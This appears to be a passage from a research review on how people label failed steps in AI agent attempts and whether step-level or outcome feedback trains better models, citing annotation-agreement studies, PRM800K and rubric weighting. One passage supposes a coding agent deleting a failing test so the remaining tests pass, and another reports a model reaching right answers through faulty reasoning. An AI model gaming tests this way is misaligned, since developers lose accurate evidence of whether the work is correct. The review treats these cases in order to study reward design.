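The last two columns are rough estimates, based on the assumption that students who guessed were equally likely to pick any of 156 steps and picked each role in proportion to its frequency in the final labels.

The table measures the trade-off directly, because the people and the trajectories are the same in every row. Raw agreement is 26 points lower on the exact step than on the responsible role. But a good part of the agreement on roles is due to chance, since a team has only two to seven of them. After correcting for chance, agreement falls from 0.51 on the role to 0.40 on the step, so the more precise judgment is somewhat less reliable here, but the gap is much smaller than in the raw figures.

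Naming the exact step probably still gives more information than naming the role. If the students' errors are independent and two students rarely make the same wrong choice, agreement of 40.3% means that each is right about 63% of the time, because 0.63 squared is 0.40. If the errors are also spread evenly, each answer carries about 3.7 bits. If instead some failures are obvious to everyone and the students guess on the rest, accuracy is only about 40% and each answer carries about 2.0 bits, slightly less than the 2.1 bits or so from a perfect answer about the role. These estimates assume that each failure has one correct step.

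Agreement is higher still for verdicts on whole attempts, reaching 98.6% and a kappa of 0.88 in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table, because the annotators judged different agents on different tasks and had a list of criteria to check. It is unknown how much of the gap between 0.88 and 0.40 comes from precision and how much from the material.

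### Why the disagreements are large

When two students in *LongRCA Bench* chose different steps, their answers were scattered almost as widely as random choices. Of the 185 mismatched pairs, 31 (17%) were within five steps of each other and 118 (64%) were more than 20 steps apart. If both students had chosen at random, about 6% would have been within five steps and 76% more than 20 steps apart. A developer therefore couldn't resolve most of these disagreements by treating neighbouring steps as equivalent.

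The students' answers about roles help explain why. When two students blamed the same role, 59% of them also chose the same step. When they blamed different roles, only 4% did, and their choices were a median of 42 steps apart. These pairs evidently explained the failure differently. In one software task, the reference cause is an instruction at step 27 to write a new piece of code, which didn't mention connecting it to the rest of the program. A student who thought the programmer should have noticed the omission would choose a much later step. Even among pairs who blamed the same role, 24% chose steps more than 20 apart.

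Disagreements about steps can't be averaged the way scores can. A 5 and a 7 average to a sensible score, but step 27 and step 91 average to step 59, which neither student chose and which may be harmless. A developer with several answers has to take a vote, ask the annotators to discuss the case or keep more than one candidate step. For the final labels, two experts reviewed the disagreements, and the researchers excluded 60 of the 1,200 reviewed trajectories, including cases that stayed ambiguous.

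More practice might help. Pairs agreed on the exact step 24.7% of the time in the practice round and 40.3% later, although the definition had not changed. The two rounds used different trajectories, so easier cases may explain part of the improvement.

Even single, unresolved judgements were good enough for ranking automatic methods of finding the failed step. The researchers used their labels to compare six such methods. On the 294 trajectories with several judgements, they repeated the comparison 10,000 times, each time picking one student's answer at random for each trajectory. The same method came first every time, and the full ranking changed in fewer than 2% of the repetitions. Errors in the labels largely cancel out in a ranking over hundreds of trajectories, but a developer who wants to know why one particular attempt failed needs the label for that attempt to be right.

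### Why some studies report much higher agreement

Qi and colleagues later built a dataset of critical errors, with three annotators for each trajectory. On 400 customer-service attempts they report a kappa of 0.91, more than twice the corrected figure for exact steps in *LongRCA Bench*. Agreement was probably higher partly because the material was easier. These attempts averaged 29 steps, and the airline and shop tasks came with written policies. In one attempt, the agent offered to upgrade a single flight to business class although the policy required the same class throughout a booking. An annotator can find the sentence where the agent breaks such a rule. The annotators also received the full task specification and a list of the requirements the attempt had failed to meet.

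On software tasks averaging 120 steps, the reported kappa is 0.67, but this excludes the hardest cases. The researchers began with 110 trajectories and dropped 24 because no two of the three annotators chose the same step. Pairs of annotators agreed 66.7% of the time on the remaining 86 and, by definition, never on the dropped 24, so agreement over all 110 was about 52%. As with the filtered preference grades in the HelpSteer datasets, the unfiltered figure is a better measure of how well people can do the task.

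All three annotators had also seen the same three AI diagnoses before they answered. The models' proposed steps matched the final labels 53% to 77% of the time on the customer-service attempts and 31% to 56% of the time on the software tasks. The diagnoses could still have influenced the annotators even though, as Qi and colleagues point out, no single model consistently determined the labels. People who start from the same short list of candidates are more likely to agree on one of them, whether or not it is right. Without a group of annotators who worked unaided, we can't tell how much of the agreement came from the diagnoses.

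In *Failure as a Process*, an AI model drafted every label with supporting evidence, and two people then reviewed each failed trajectory independently. Their kappas ranged from 0.78 to 0.94. The drafts may have raised agreement, as may the short trajectories, which had a median of 27 steps. The highest figures, for the three marked steps, are weighted kappas, which give partial credit for near misses. If the true position of the decisive error varies between trajectories with a standard deviation of 15 steps, and the weights are based on squared distance, two annotators could typically differ by five steps and still reach 0.94. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the annotators chose exactly the same step, so their result can't be compared directly with the 40.3% in *LongRCA Bench*.

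Some high figures measure how often annotators match a dataset's final labels, rather than how often they agree with each other. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 artificial trajectories, about half of them unsafe, averaging nine turns. It has no step labels, but each unsafe trajectory has labels for the source of the risk, the failure mode and the resulting harm. Three annotators independently labelled 50 unsafe trajectories. They matched the final labels 84.7% of the time on the source of the risk and on the harm, and 67.3% of the time on the failure mode, which had 14 categories with similar meanings.

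If two people each match a reference on 84.7% of sources and their errors are independent, they agree with each other on about 72%. The same calculation gives about 46% for failure modes. These estimates are much closer than the original match rates to the 66.1% for roles and 40.3% for steps in *LongRCA Bench*, even though the trajectories behind them are far shorter.

*ATBench* also suggests that people reviewing a label may accept one they wouldn't have chosen themselves. Before the release, five reviewers checked labels produced by the automatic process that had generated the trajectories. They changed 5 of the 1,000 verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe" and 165 of about 1,500 detailed labels. They changed about 13% of the failure-mode labels, but the three annotators who chose the failure mode themselves differed from the corrected labels 33% of the time. Li and colleagues asked the reviewers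 to change labels that the trajectory didn't adequately support, so a reviewer could accept a defensible label even if she would have chosen a different one. The same could easily happen if an AI suggests which step failed and an expert reviews the suggestion.

### Does the named step explain the failure?

If annotators all choose the first error message, their answers will be reliable but often too late. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested validity by restarting a coding agent from intermediate points of its own failed attempts. Let V_t be the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from the situation after step t. The loss at step t is

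$$\Delta_t = V_{t-1} - V_t$$

In a failed attempt, the losses over all the steps add up to V_0, the agent's chance of success at the start. If the agent normally solves a task half the time, that total is 0.5, and a step that lowers its chance of success from 0.4 to 0.1 accounts for 60% of it.

To estimate these probabilities, the researchers replayed the recorded commands up to a given step, let the agent continue from there several times and ran the task's tests on each result. They ran eight continuations from each of several regularly spaced steps and up to 32 from steps on either side of the largest drop in probability, for an average of 331 per trajectory. The main experiment covered 47 failed attempts at tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight tries, because the chance of success can't drop on a task the agent always fails.

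Most of the labels tested came from four AI judges. They named 162 steps, and the agent's chance of success did not drop at 66% of them. Only seven labels fell in the interval with the largest drop.

One person with a software engineering background also labelled 30 of the failed attempts, mixed with ten successful ones, without knowing which were which. The labeller wrongly found a mistake in one of the successes and found no mistake in seven of the failures. Of the 23 steps named in the other failures, two fell in the interval where the agent's chances dropped most, three came before it and 18 came after it, including ten past the measured point of no return. The researchers directly measured the change in the agent's chances at ten of the named steps and found no drop at five.

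In one attempt, the agent decided to look for the bug in the wrong part of the program and then, at step 6, ran a harmless file search. At that step, its successes fell from 9 in 32 continuations to none in 32. Three AI judges placed the mistake at step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full, and the human annotator placed it at step 20. Readers of a trajectory naturally look for written evidence of a mistake, which may appear well after the agent has committed to a wrong idea.

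In 30 of the 47 failures, no single step accounted for half of the loss. The agent's chance of success fell over many steps, so the question of which step failed had no good answer. This may also explain some of the disagreement between annotators, because two annotators who name different steps are both partly right if each step did part of the damage.

The measured loss is also an imperfect standard, because it compares each step with what the same agent usually does. If an agent misreads the same instruction in nearly every run, its chance of success is already low before the misreading, so the measured loss is almost zero, even though an engineer would be right to call the misreading a mistake. The measured loss also depends on how many steps the agent has left.

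The estimates are noisy too. With 16 continuations on either side of a named step, a true fall in the agent's chance of success from 30% to 20% would show no drop about a third of the time. If nothing had changed at any of the human annotator's ten steps, we would expect to see no drop at five or six of them, which is close to the actual result. But ten steps are too few to rule out moderate losses. In simulations, the full procedure found the exact step with the largest loss only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. Estimates of the point of no return were more reliable, because the researchers could keep sampling until they were confident that the agent's chance of success was below 15%. None of these studies compared the points of no return that people named with measured ones.

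A label can also be useful without marking the largest drop. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, agents took over failed attempts partway through. In some runs they got no hint, in some a warning that an earlier error existed, and in others the error's location as recorded by human annotators. The location raised the recovery rate by up to 20.3 percentage points and helped nearly three times as much as the warning alone, so the annotators had evidently found something the agents needed to know. But the location hint also named the application and the type of error, so the step number may not have been its most useful part.

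## Does feedback on each step train better than feedback on the result?

Experts often disagree about which step of a failed attempt went wrong, so step labels are worth collecting only if they improve training much more than outcome labels do. Researchers have compared the two mainly on mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer and people can check the steps. They call training on outcome labels *outcome supervision* and training on step labels *process supervision*.

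### What the learner has to work out

Suppose an agent takes 12 steps, and its total reward is the sum of the rewards for each step:

$$R = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_{12}$$

An outcome label gives the learner only R, which is one equation with 12 unknowns. To solve this credit-assignment problem, the learner has to compare attempts. If two attempts are identical up to step 6 and only one succeeds, the difference in outcome probably comes from the later steps. Step labels supply all 12 values directly. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) points out that outcome labels are least useful on hard problems, because most attempts contain an error somewhere and one more "failure" adds little information.

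Step labels also give the expert more chances to be wrong. If she labels each step correctly 95% of the time and her errors are independent, she labels all 12 steps correctly with probability

$$0.95^{12} = 0.54$$

so only 54% of solutions are labelled without error. How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the labels. If he accepts a solution only when every step passes, she will reject 46% of flawless solutions, which is far worse than a single verdict that is right 95% of the time. But a reward model that learns from each label separately still gets correct labels 95% of the time, and similar steps in other solutions help to correct the rest. With 150 steps, she would pass only about one flawless trajectory in 2,200. To pass half of them, she would have to be right on 99.5% of steps.

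Many datasets label steps only up to the first error. One reason, given in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), is that it may be unclear what "correct" means after that point. For example, step 6 may follow perfectly from a wrong step 5. Stopping at the first error also limits the labeler's work. Lightman and colleagues note that when there is no answer to check against, deciding whether a solution is correct already means looking for its first mistake, so marking its location takes little extra work.

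Under this rule, the expert searches for the first mistake instead of judging 12 steps separately, and when she is wrong, she tends to place it too early. If the first mistake is at step 5, she finds it 77% of the time, stops at an earlier, sound step 19% of the time and reads past it 4% of the time. The rule also suits mathematics better than agent tasks, because agents can repair their errors. In the failed trajectories that Qi and colleagues studied, agents repaired more than half of them.

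### Grade-school problems

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. Outcome labels needed no human judgement because a program checked the model's answer against the reference answer.

Feedback on steps took two forms. Some models imitated complete solutions that people had written. The researchers also trained a reward model on human step labels. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if it contained wrong information or if the model would have to undo it to reach the correct solution. All earlier steps counted as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. To make the most of the annotators' time,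 the researchers chose problems where the model's majority answer was wrong. They discarded about 20% of the data because annotators agreed poorly or called the problem ambiguous, which left 1,560 labelled solutions.

Each trained model wrote 96 solutions per test problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. Human raters then checked the reasoning behind 200 correct answers from each model.

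| Training | Choice among solutions | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning behind correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Step reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
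| Human-written solutions, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then step reward model | Step reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Uesato and colleagues report that reasoning errors among correct answers fell from 14.0% to 3.4%, but this drop doesn't measure the effect of step labels. The 14.0% comes from PaLM, an earlier and larger model that had only been shown a few worked examples, and the 3.4% comes from a model trained with an outcome reward model. The third and fourth rows are a fairer comparison because they differ only in the training. Human-written solutions made a small difference to final answers (14.8% wrong against 16.6%) and a large one to reasoning (4.4% flawed against 12.4%). A model trained on final answers can learn to reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. One such model correctly worked out how many face masks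 a man uses in two days, but wrote that "there are 2 days in a day".

The human step labels added very little. Replacing the outcome reward model with the step reward model lowered reasoning errors from 4.4% to 3.5% in one comparison and raised them from 3.4% to 3.8% in the other. However, the outcome reward model was trained on far more data, roughly 680,000 automatic labels from 96 solutions to each of about 7,100 problems.

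The outcome reward model had also learned to judge steps, although it was trained on outcome labels. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time and the outcome labels only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that spotting a faulty step is easier for the model than working out the answer. When they used this reward model for reinforcement learning, reasoning errors fell to 5.5%, even without training the model to imitate human-written solutions. They warn that this may not work outside mathematics, because wrong reasoning rarely leads to the right answer there, but bad behaviour in other fields can produce a good result.

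The raters who checked the reasoning also disagreed a lot. For the model whose reasoning was rated flawed 12.4% of the time, at least one of two raters found a flaw in 22.8% of solutions, but both did in only 2.1%. If the two were equally strict, their kappa was about 0.05. For the model with a 3.4% rate, the two raters never found a flaw in the same solution. These ratings can't reliably identify flawed solutions, but they can still show a difference between two models, as long as the raters raised false alarms equally often for both.

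### 800,000 step labels

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected far more human labels on harder material. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to competition problems from the MATH collection. A version of GPT-4 generated the solutions.

Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. The neutral label was for unclear cases, such as a step that was technically valid but misleading or a poor idea. The written instructions defined it slightly differently, as a step that was correct and reasonable but made no progress. The label let the researchers decide later how to treat these steps. The choice made little difference to the final score, which was 78.2% when neutral steps counted as positive and 77.4% when they counted as negative.

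For most of the dataset, labellers stopped at the first negative step. They saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, so that they wouldn't favour one route to the answer. Before starting, they had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) infers from this that up to 25% of the labels may be wrong. That may be too pessimistic, because if the threshold applied to whole solutions, with about 11 labelled steps each, 75% would correspond to about 97% accuracy per step.

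The researchers mostly picked "convincing" wrong solutions, which the current reward model rated highly but an automatic check had shown to have the wrong final answer, because the reward model would have learned little from obvious mistakes. Each solution therefore contained a mistake that the reward model had evidently missed, and the labellers had to find it. The researchers retrained the reward model after each of ten rounds and used it to choose the next batch.

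To test the step reward model, the researchers had it choose the best of up to 1,860 solutions to each problem. It scored each solution by multiplying together its estimated probabilities that each step was correct. (This slightly penalises long solutions, since 12 steps at 0.95 score 0.54 and six score 0.74.) The chosen solutions were correct for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. For comparison, the researchers trained an outcome reward model on 100 solutions per problem, labelled by an automatic check of the final answer. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the step reward model did much better than both. On 234 newer exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the step reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

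This is the best evidence that human step labels can be worth collecting, but it isn't a controlled comparison, because the two reward models learned from different solutions and the outcome model had about ten times as many. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which smaller reward models learned from identical solutions. Labelling enough of them by hand would have cost too much, so they used the large step reward model to label either every step up to the first error or only the solution as a whole. They made a third set of labels by checking only the final answer. Step labels worked best at every amount of data, followed by the large model's outcome labels and then by the final-answer labels, which mark a solution correct even if it reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

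The controlled experiment therefore shows the value of detailed feedback from a consistent labeller, but not how much of that value remains when people disagree or make mistakes. The estimate that choosing convincing wrong solutions to label makes each label 2.6 times as useful has the same limitation, because it also rests on automatic labels.

Lightman and colleagues suggest that the amount of data explains why their results differ from those of Uesato and colleagues, who had about one-fiftieth as many human-labelled solutions. In the controlled experiment, a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels, and step labels outperformed them as the number of step labels grew. Uesato and colleagues used their reward models to train the model that wrote the solutions, whereas Lightman and colleagues used theirs only to select among solutions. The gains Lightman and colleagues found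 therefore don't show that reinforcement learning with human step labels would produce a better agent.

### When outcomes are enough in theory

Step labels may help in experiments only because current methods make poor use of outcomes. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes needs no more data than learning from steps, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. The theorem applies to a fixed collection of recorded attempts. The learner first estimates rewards for individual steps that add up to the known total reward of each attempt. It then uses these estimates as step labels in any method designed for them.

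Let J(π) be the true average reward of a policy π (a way of choosing actions), and Ĵ(π) the average that the fitted rewards predict. With n recorded attempts of H steps each, and totals between 0 and 1, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ

$$|\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \le \text{constant} \times H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(N/\delta)}{n}}$$

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and C measures *coverage*. To find C, take each action in each situation and divide how often π takes it there by how often the recorded attempts did. C is the largest of these ratios. It is high if the new policy often does things that the data rarely show.

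Suppose each of 12 steps offers two actions, and the situation depends only on the step number. Actions in the recorded attempts were chosen at random, while the new policy always chooses the first action. The policy takes that action twice as often as it appears in the data, so C is 2. Yet the policy's exact sequence of 12 actions appears in only one recorded attempt in 4,096. Jia and colleagues prove that coverage of single steps is enough for learning from outcomes. Many researchers had assumed that it requires coverage of whole sequences, which gets twice as hard with each extra step.

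Errors can cancel, which makes the proof difficult. For example, the learner could overrate step 3 by 0.2, underrate step 9 by 0.2 and still get every recorded total right. A new policy that kept step 3 but changed step 9 might then look much better than it is.

The proof rules this out by assuming the Markov property, which means that what happens next depends only on the current situation, not on how the agent got there. Suppose many attempts pass through the same situation at step 6. Any common beginning can then be followed by any common ending. If the learner's errors added up to +0.2 over one beginning and −0.1 over another, no single ending could cancel both, and some totals would be wrong. Because the totals fit, the errors must add up to about the same amount over all common beginnings, and all common endings must cancel that amount. The running error is therefore almost fixed at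 each common situation, so a new policy that stays mostly within common situations, as a low C ensures, can't build up a large error.

The individual step rewards may still be wrong, provided their errors cancel. The theorem therefore helps a developer choose a good policy, but not work out why a particular attempt failed.

### From the theorem to real agents

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, find that using one outcome label per attempt instead of a reward for every step multiplies the number of attempts needed by the number of steps in the worst case. Ignoring constants, that is 12 times as many attempts for 12 steps and 150 times as many for 150 steps. If a program checks the results, the extra attempts take only computing time. If an engineer has to read every attempt, labeling the steps would save time overall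 in these cases, even if it doubled the time spent on each attempt.

This comparison assumes that the step labels are right on average. If an expert labels each step correctly with probability p and errs equally often in both directions, the measured difference between good and bad steps shrinks to 2p − 1 times its true size, so the learner needs roughly 1/(2p − 1)² times as many labels. At 95% accuracy, this is only 1.2 times as many. For a 12-step task, noise would cancel the twelvefold advantage only if accuracy fell to about 64%. Bias is more dangerous than noise. If experts regularly blame the step where an agent states a mistake instead of the step where it made the mistake, more labels will train the reward model more strongly to penalize the wrong step.

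Training on outcomes can also fail badly, even with good coverage. Jia and colleagues assume that the total reward is the sum of the rewards for each step. But Ren and Xie consider tasks that succeed only if every step does, and prove that the number of attempts a learner needs may double with each added step. By their bound, getting close to the best policy can take more than 1,000 attempts for 12 steps and more than 268 million for 30, because random attempts almost never succeed and failures look alike. Real agents are usually better off, since they start from a trained model that already solves some tasks and can recover from some errors.

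*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that collect new attempts as they learn. With good coverage, outcomes are again almost as good as step rewards. But the paper also gives a family of two-step problems, described by d features, in which a learner needs about d² attempts with step rewards and exponentially many in d with only outcomes. Outcomes alone may therefore not be enough, even when a task is short.

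For language models, the most serious limitation is that two attempts rarely share a situation once they diverge, because a model's next step can depend on everything it has read and written so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of single steps then becomes coverage of whole attempts, which their theorem was meant to avoid. In a related setting, where a model has to stay fairly close to its original behaviour, *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves that learning from outcomes alone must take longer as coverage of whole sequences gets worse.

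The worst-case results ignore that, in practice, reward models generalise between similar situations. Jia and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model that learned directly from outcomes, as a sign that the advantage of step labels may be less fundamental than researchers had thought. The theory doesn't settle which kind of feedback is better for a particular agent with a limited budget. That depends on how often the agent succeeds, how long its attempts are and whether a person has to check them.

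### Step labels without people

A program that can check results can also be used to label steps. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* describes a method called Math-Shepherd, in which a language model continues a solution several times from a given step, much as Shen and colleagues restarted a coding agent partway through its failed attempts. The step's label is the share of these continuations, or *rollouts*, that reach the correct answer.

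How the developer turns these shares into rewards matters. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding each step by the *change* in the chance of success leaves the best policy unchanged, while rewarding it by the chance itself can lead to a worse one. Suppose a coding agent can either patch a symptom, which works 90% of the time, or fix the underlying cause. The agent currently manages to fix the cause only 30% of the time, but would always succeed if it chose the right second step.

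| | Chance of success after step 1 | After step 2 | Sum of chances | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the symptom | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Fix the cause, with the right second step | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

The last column assumes that the current agent chooses each option half the time, so its chance of success at the start is 0.6. The patch has the higher total when the chances of success are added up, because it looks promising for longer, but the fix, which is the better choice, has the higher total when the changes in that chance are added up instead.

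Rollout labels can also be unreliable. If a model succeeds from a sound step only one time in ten, eight continuations will all fail 43% of the time. More rollouts reduce this noise but require more computation, and *SCAN* (2025) names noise and computation as the method's two main problems. Rollouts are also biased by the model that produces them. A weak model may fail from a good step, while a strong one may correct an earlier mistake, which makes the faulty step look sound. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) calls this second problem "reflection-induced overestimation". *Athena* (2025) keeps only the steps that receive the same label from a weak and a strong model, which should remove many errors of both kinds.

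*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares human and automatic labels. One reward model was trained on 264,000 human-labeled examples from PRM800K. Others were trained on larger sets labeled using rollouts or a language model acting as a judge. Training on human labels gave the best results on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution. Training on rollout labels gave the worst results, despite using the most data. The human labels covered only MATH problems, but their advantage extended to harder competition problems.

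When the same reward models were used to choose the best of eight solutions, the order reversed, with the model trained on rollout labels doing best and the one trained on human labels doing worst. The difference between human labels and labels from the language model judge was small, with averages of 64.9% and 65.3% over seven benchmarks. The reversal makes sense because rollouts estimate how likely a solution is to reach the correct answer, whereas people judge whether a step is right. Human step labels are therefore more useful to a developer who needs to find mistakes than to one who only wants more correct answers.

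Some step labels need neither people nor rollouts. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* generates planning problems in which exact rules can grade each step, using a scale with more than PRM800K's three levels. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) attaches a programmatic check to each operation, based on the operation's declared input and output types. These checks are precise and consistent, but they only cover properties that someone can write as rules. For example, a type check can show that a search returned a list of files, but not that the search was a sensible idea.

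### Agents that use tools

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* also notes that the correctness of a single action is less clear-cut for agents than for mathematics, so developers have to estimate it from eventual outcomes. *PRO-Step* (2026) does this for agents that answer questions by searching for documents. Its training signal combines the quality of the final answer with a step reward model's score, which has less weight. The step reward model learned from labels by another language model. The research team used human labels only to check these, labelling 50 trajectories by hand and agreeing with the language model on 84% of steps. If disagreements are independent, a person and the model would agree on every step of a three-step attempt about 59% of the time. The check is useful, but it doesn't show whether human labels would have trained a better agent.

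Rollouts are less attractive for longer tasks. Shen and colleagues needed hundreds of continuations per trajectory on average, and they could run them only because the agent's commands could be replayed. An agent that sends emails or changes a live database can't easily return to an earlier step and try again. The students who labelled *LongRCA Bench* took 30 to 40 minutes per trajectory, so for some tasks human labels may well cost less than rollouts, even if they are less consistent.

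Human judgement of steps can also catch problems that outcome feedback misses. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and feedback on steps otherwise. Tests of an agent's code are often reliable but incomplete. If a coding agent deletes a failing test, the remaining tests pass and the outcome label is "success". Rollouts from that step would also succeed, so automatic step labels would mark the deletion as correct too. An engineer who reads the step can reject it, provided she judges the action itself rather than its result.

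## Does it help to judge separate criteria?

Besides labeling the steps of an attempt, an expert can judge separately whether the bug is gone, whether anything else broke and whether the agent's final report is accurate. A *rubric* is a list of such criteria, each usually marked as met or not met. In principle, a rubric gives the developer the detail of a fine scale without its unreliability.

### From verdicts to a total

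Before training an agent on these verdicts, the developer usually combines them into one number. Let c_i be 1 if the attempt meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and let w_i be the weight of that criterion. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, give the usual formula:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i \max(w_i, 0)}$$

Harmful behaviour gets a negative weight that counts only in the numerator of the score, so a perfect attempt scores 1.

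| Criterion | Weight | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reported bug no longer occurs | 5 | met | not met |
| Everything that worked before still works | 3 | not met | met |
| A new test reproduces the bug | 2 | not met | met |
| The final report is accurate | 2 | met | met |
| Total | 12 | 7 | 7 |

Both attempts score 7/12, or 0.58. Attempt A fixed the bug but broke something else, while attempt B broke nothing but left the bug in place. A learner that receives only the total treats them as equally good. A developer who wants to use the difference has to keep the separate verdicts, for example by training a reward model for each criterion.

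Adding up the verdicts helps in one way, because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose an attempt meets five of ten equally weighted criteria, and the engineer judges each one correctly 90% of the time. She gets all ten right only 35% of the time, but the standard deviation of her total is 0.95 points, about half the two points assumed earlier for her direct scores. The benefit shrinks if a good or bad first impression influences all her answers. With an average correlation of 0.25 between her errors, the standard deviation rises to 1.7 points.

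*iRULER* (2026) gives a small example of total scores being more reliable than scores on separate criteria. Two writing tutors scored essays on several criteria, and their agreement (alpha) was at least 0.80 on every criterion and 0.96 on the total.

### Choosing the criteria and the weights

The tie between attempts A and B depends entirely on the weights. A scores higher, 0.62 to 0.54, if fixing the bug is worth 6 points, but B scores higher, 0.64 to 0.55, if it is worth 4. An instruction that fixing the bug matters most would allow either weight, so it wouldn't settle which attempt is better.

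Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, make this precise. Let x_i be 1 if only A meets criterion i, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The rubric supports a choice of A only if

$$\sum_i w_i x_i > 0 \quad \text{for every permitted set of weights}$$

In their example, two replies explain how to get to a campus. The first offers two options and mentions the cost, while the second gives one option and stays within twelve words. Under one permitted set of weights, the first reply wins by 0.70 to 0.30, and under another it loses by the same margin.

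If nobody has specified how to weigh the criteria, judges may apply their own weights without saying so. Pan and colleagues gave six language models exact verdicts on five criteria and told them not to pick a winner when the criteria conflicted. The models still picked one in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. Whenever a model picked the same response in both orders of presentation, that response met more criteria, as if all the criteria had equal weight. Models that reasoned before answering almost never broke the rule, but even good reasoning can't determine the weights if nobody has chosen them.

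Weights can also come from comparing criteria two at a time. In *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), a language model picked the more important criterion in each pair, and the researchers derived weights from its choices. These weights predicted preferences between responses up to 5.79% more accurately than equal weights did. The researchers warn that a model may lack the knowledge to weigh criteria in fields such as medicine, and they suggest asking experts to make the comparisons.

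Even with well-chosen weights, many small successes can make up for a serious failure. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a medical benchmark with 30 criteria per case, limits this by giving no credit to responses below a coverage threshold calibrated by physicians. But a response can meet most criteria and still contain one fatal error. To deny credit to such a response, the developer needs a criterion that sets the total score to zero when the response fails it.

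Choosing criteria because people agree on them can distort the total score. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) describes a Korean writing rubric on which essays by language models earned higher totals than students' essays. The models' essays scored higher on formal features and organisation, while the students' essays did at least as well on creativity and natural phrasing. Human readers agreed only weakly about creativity and natural phrasing. If a developer dropped those criteria, the rubric would become more reliable but would favour the models' essays even more.

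Disagreement over weights may still be a smaller problem than disagreement over the verdicts. Pan and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which people judged pairs of responses both on separate criteria and overall. They looked at 2,707 comparisons in which one response was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, so the weights couldn't affect the result. The result contradicted a person's overall choice only 0.6% of the time when it was based on that person's own verdicts on the criteria, but 28.8% of the time when it was based on other people's. The 0.6% is probably too low, because someone who already prefers a response may rate it higher on every criterion. But the 28.8% shows that people can disagree about which response is better even when the criteria don't conflict.

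### Two experiments that seem to disagree

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes training a language model to answer factual questions from supplied passages. Fifteen crowd workers, selected with a qualification test, marked three types of error in its answers. At first they marked the exact words at fault, but two workers rarely chose the same boundaries. The researchers then had them judge larger units of text, which they did much more consistently.

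| Type of error | Unit of judgement | Agreement | Corrected for chance (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | part of a sentence | 83% | 0.7 |
| False or unsupported by the passages | sentence | 92% | 0.8 |
| Missing information | whole answer | 85% | 0.6 |

The estimates in the last column come from how often each type of error appears in the training data. According to Wu and colleagues, the workers agreed more on each type of error than on which of two answers was better, because the errors had more concrete definitions.

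The researchers trained a separate reward model for each type of error. If R_k(j) is the reward from model k for segment j, the total reward for an answer is

$$R = \sum_k w_k \sum_j R_k(j)$$

minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factual accuracy and 0.3 for completeness. In one example, an answer begins by stating that water takes longer to boil at high altitude and then correctly adds that it boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence earns 0.3 for relevance and loses 0.5 for accuracy, while the second earns both rewards. A single reward of −0.35 for the whole answer, as in standard training on comparisons, wouldn't show which sentence was wrong.

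The same workers also judged pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a second language model on these preferences. Each kind of feedback took about six minutes per question. The model trained on separate errors made fewer mistakes of fact and relevance. Its answers were also more complete in 19.5% of 200 test cases and less complete in 9.5%. Judges preferred its answers overall in 30.5% of cases and the other model's in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. This difference, 61 wins to 49, could easily be due to chance.

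The weights also affected what the model learned. Halving the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 made answers 46% longer. By the reward models' estimates, the share of relevant text fell from 64% to 43%, while the share of sentences without factual errors rose from 76% to 86%. When the researchers removed the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages. The workers' verdicts were the same in every version, so these differences came from the researchers' choice of weights.

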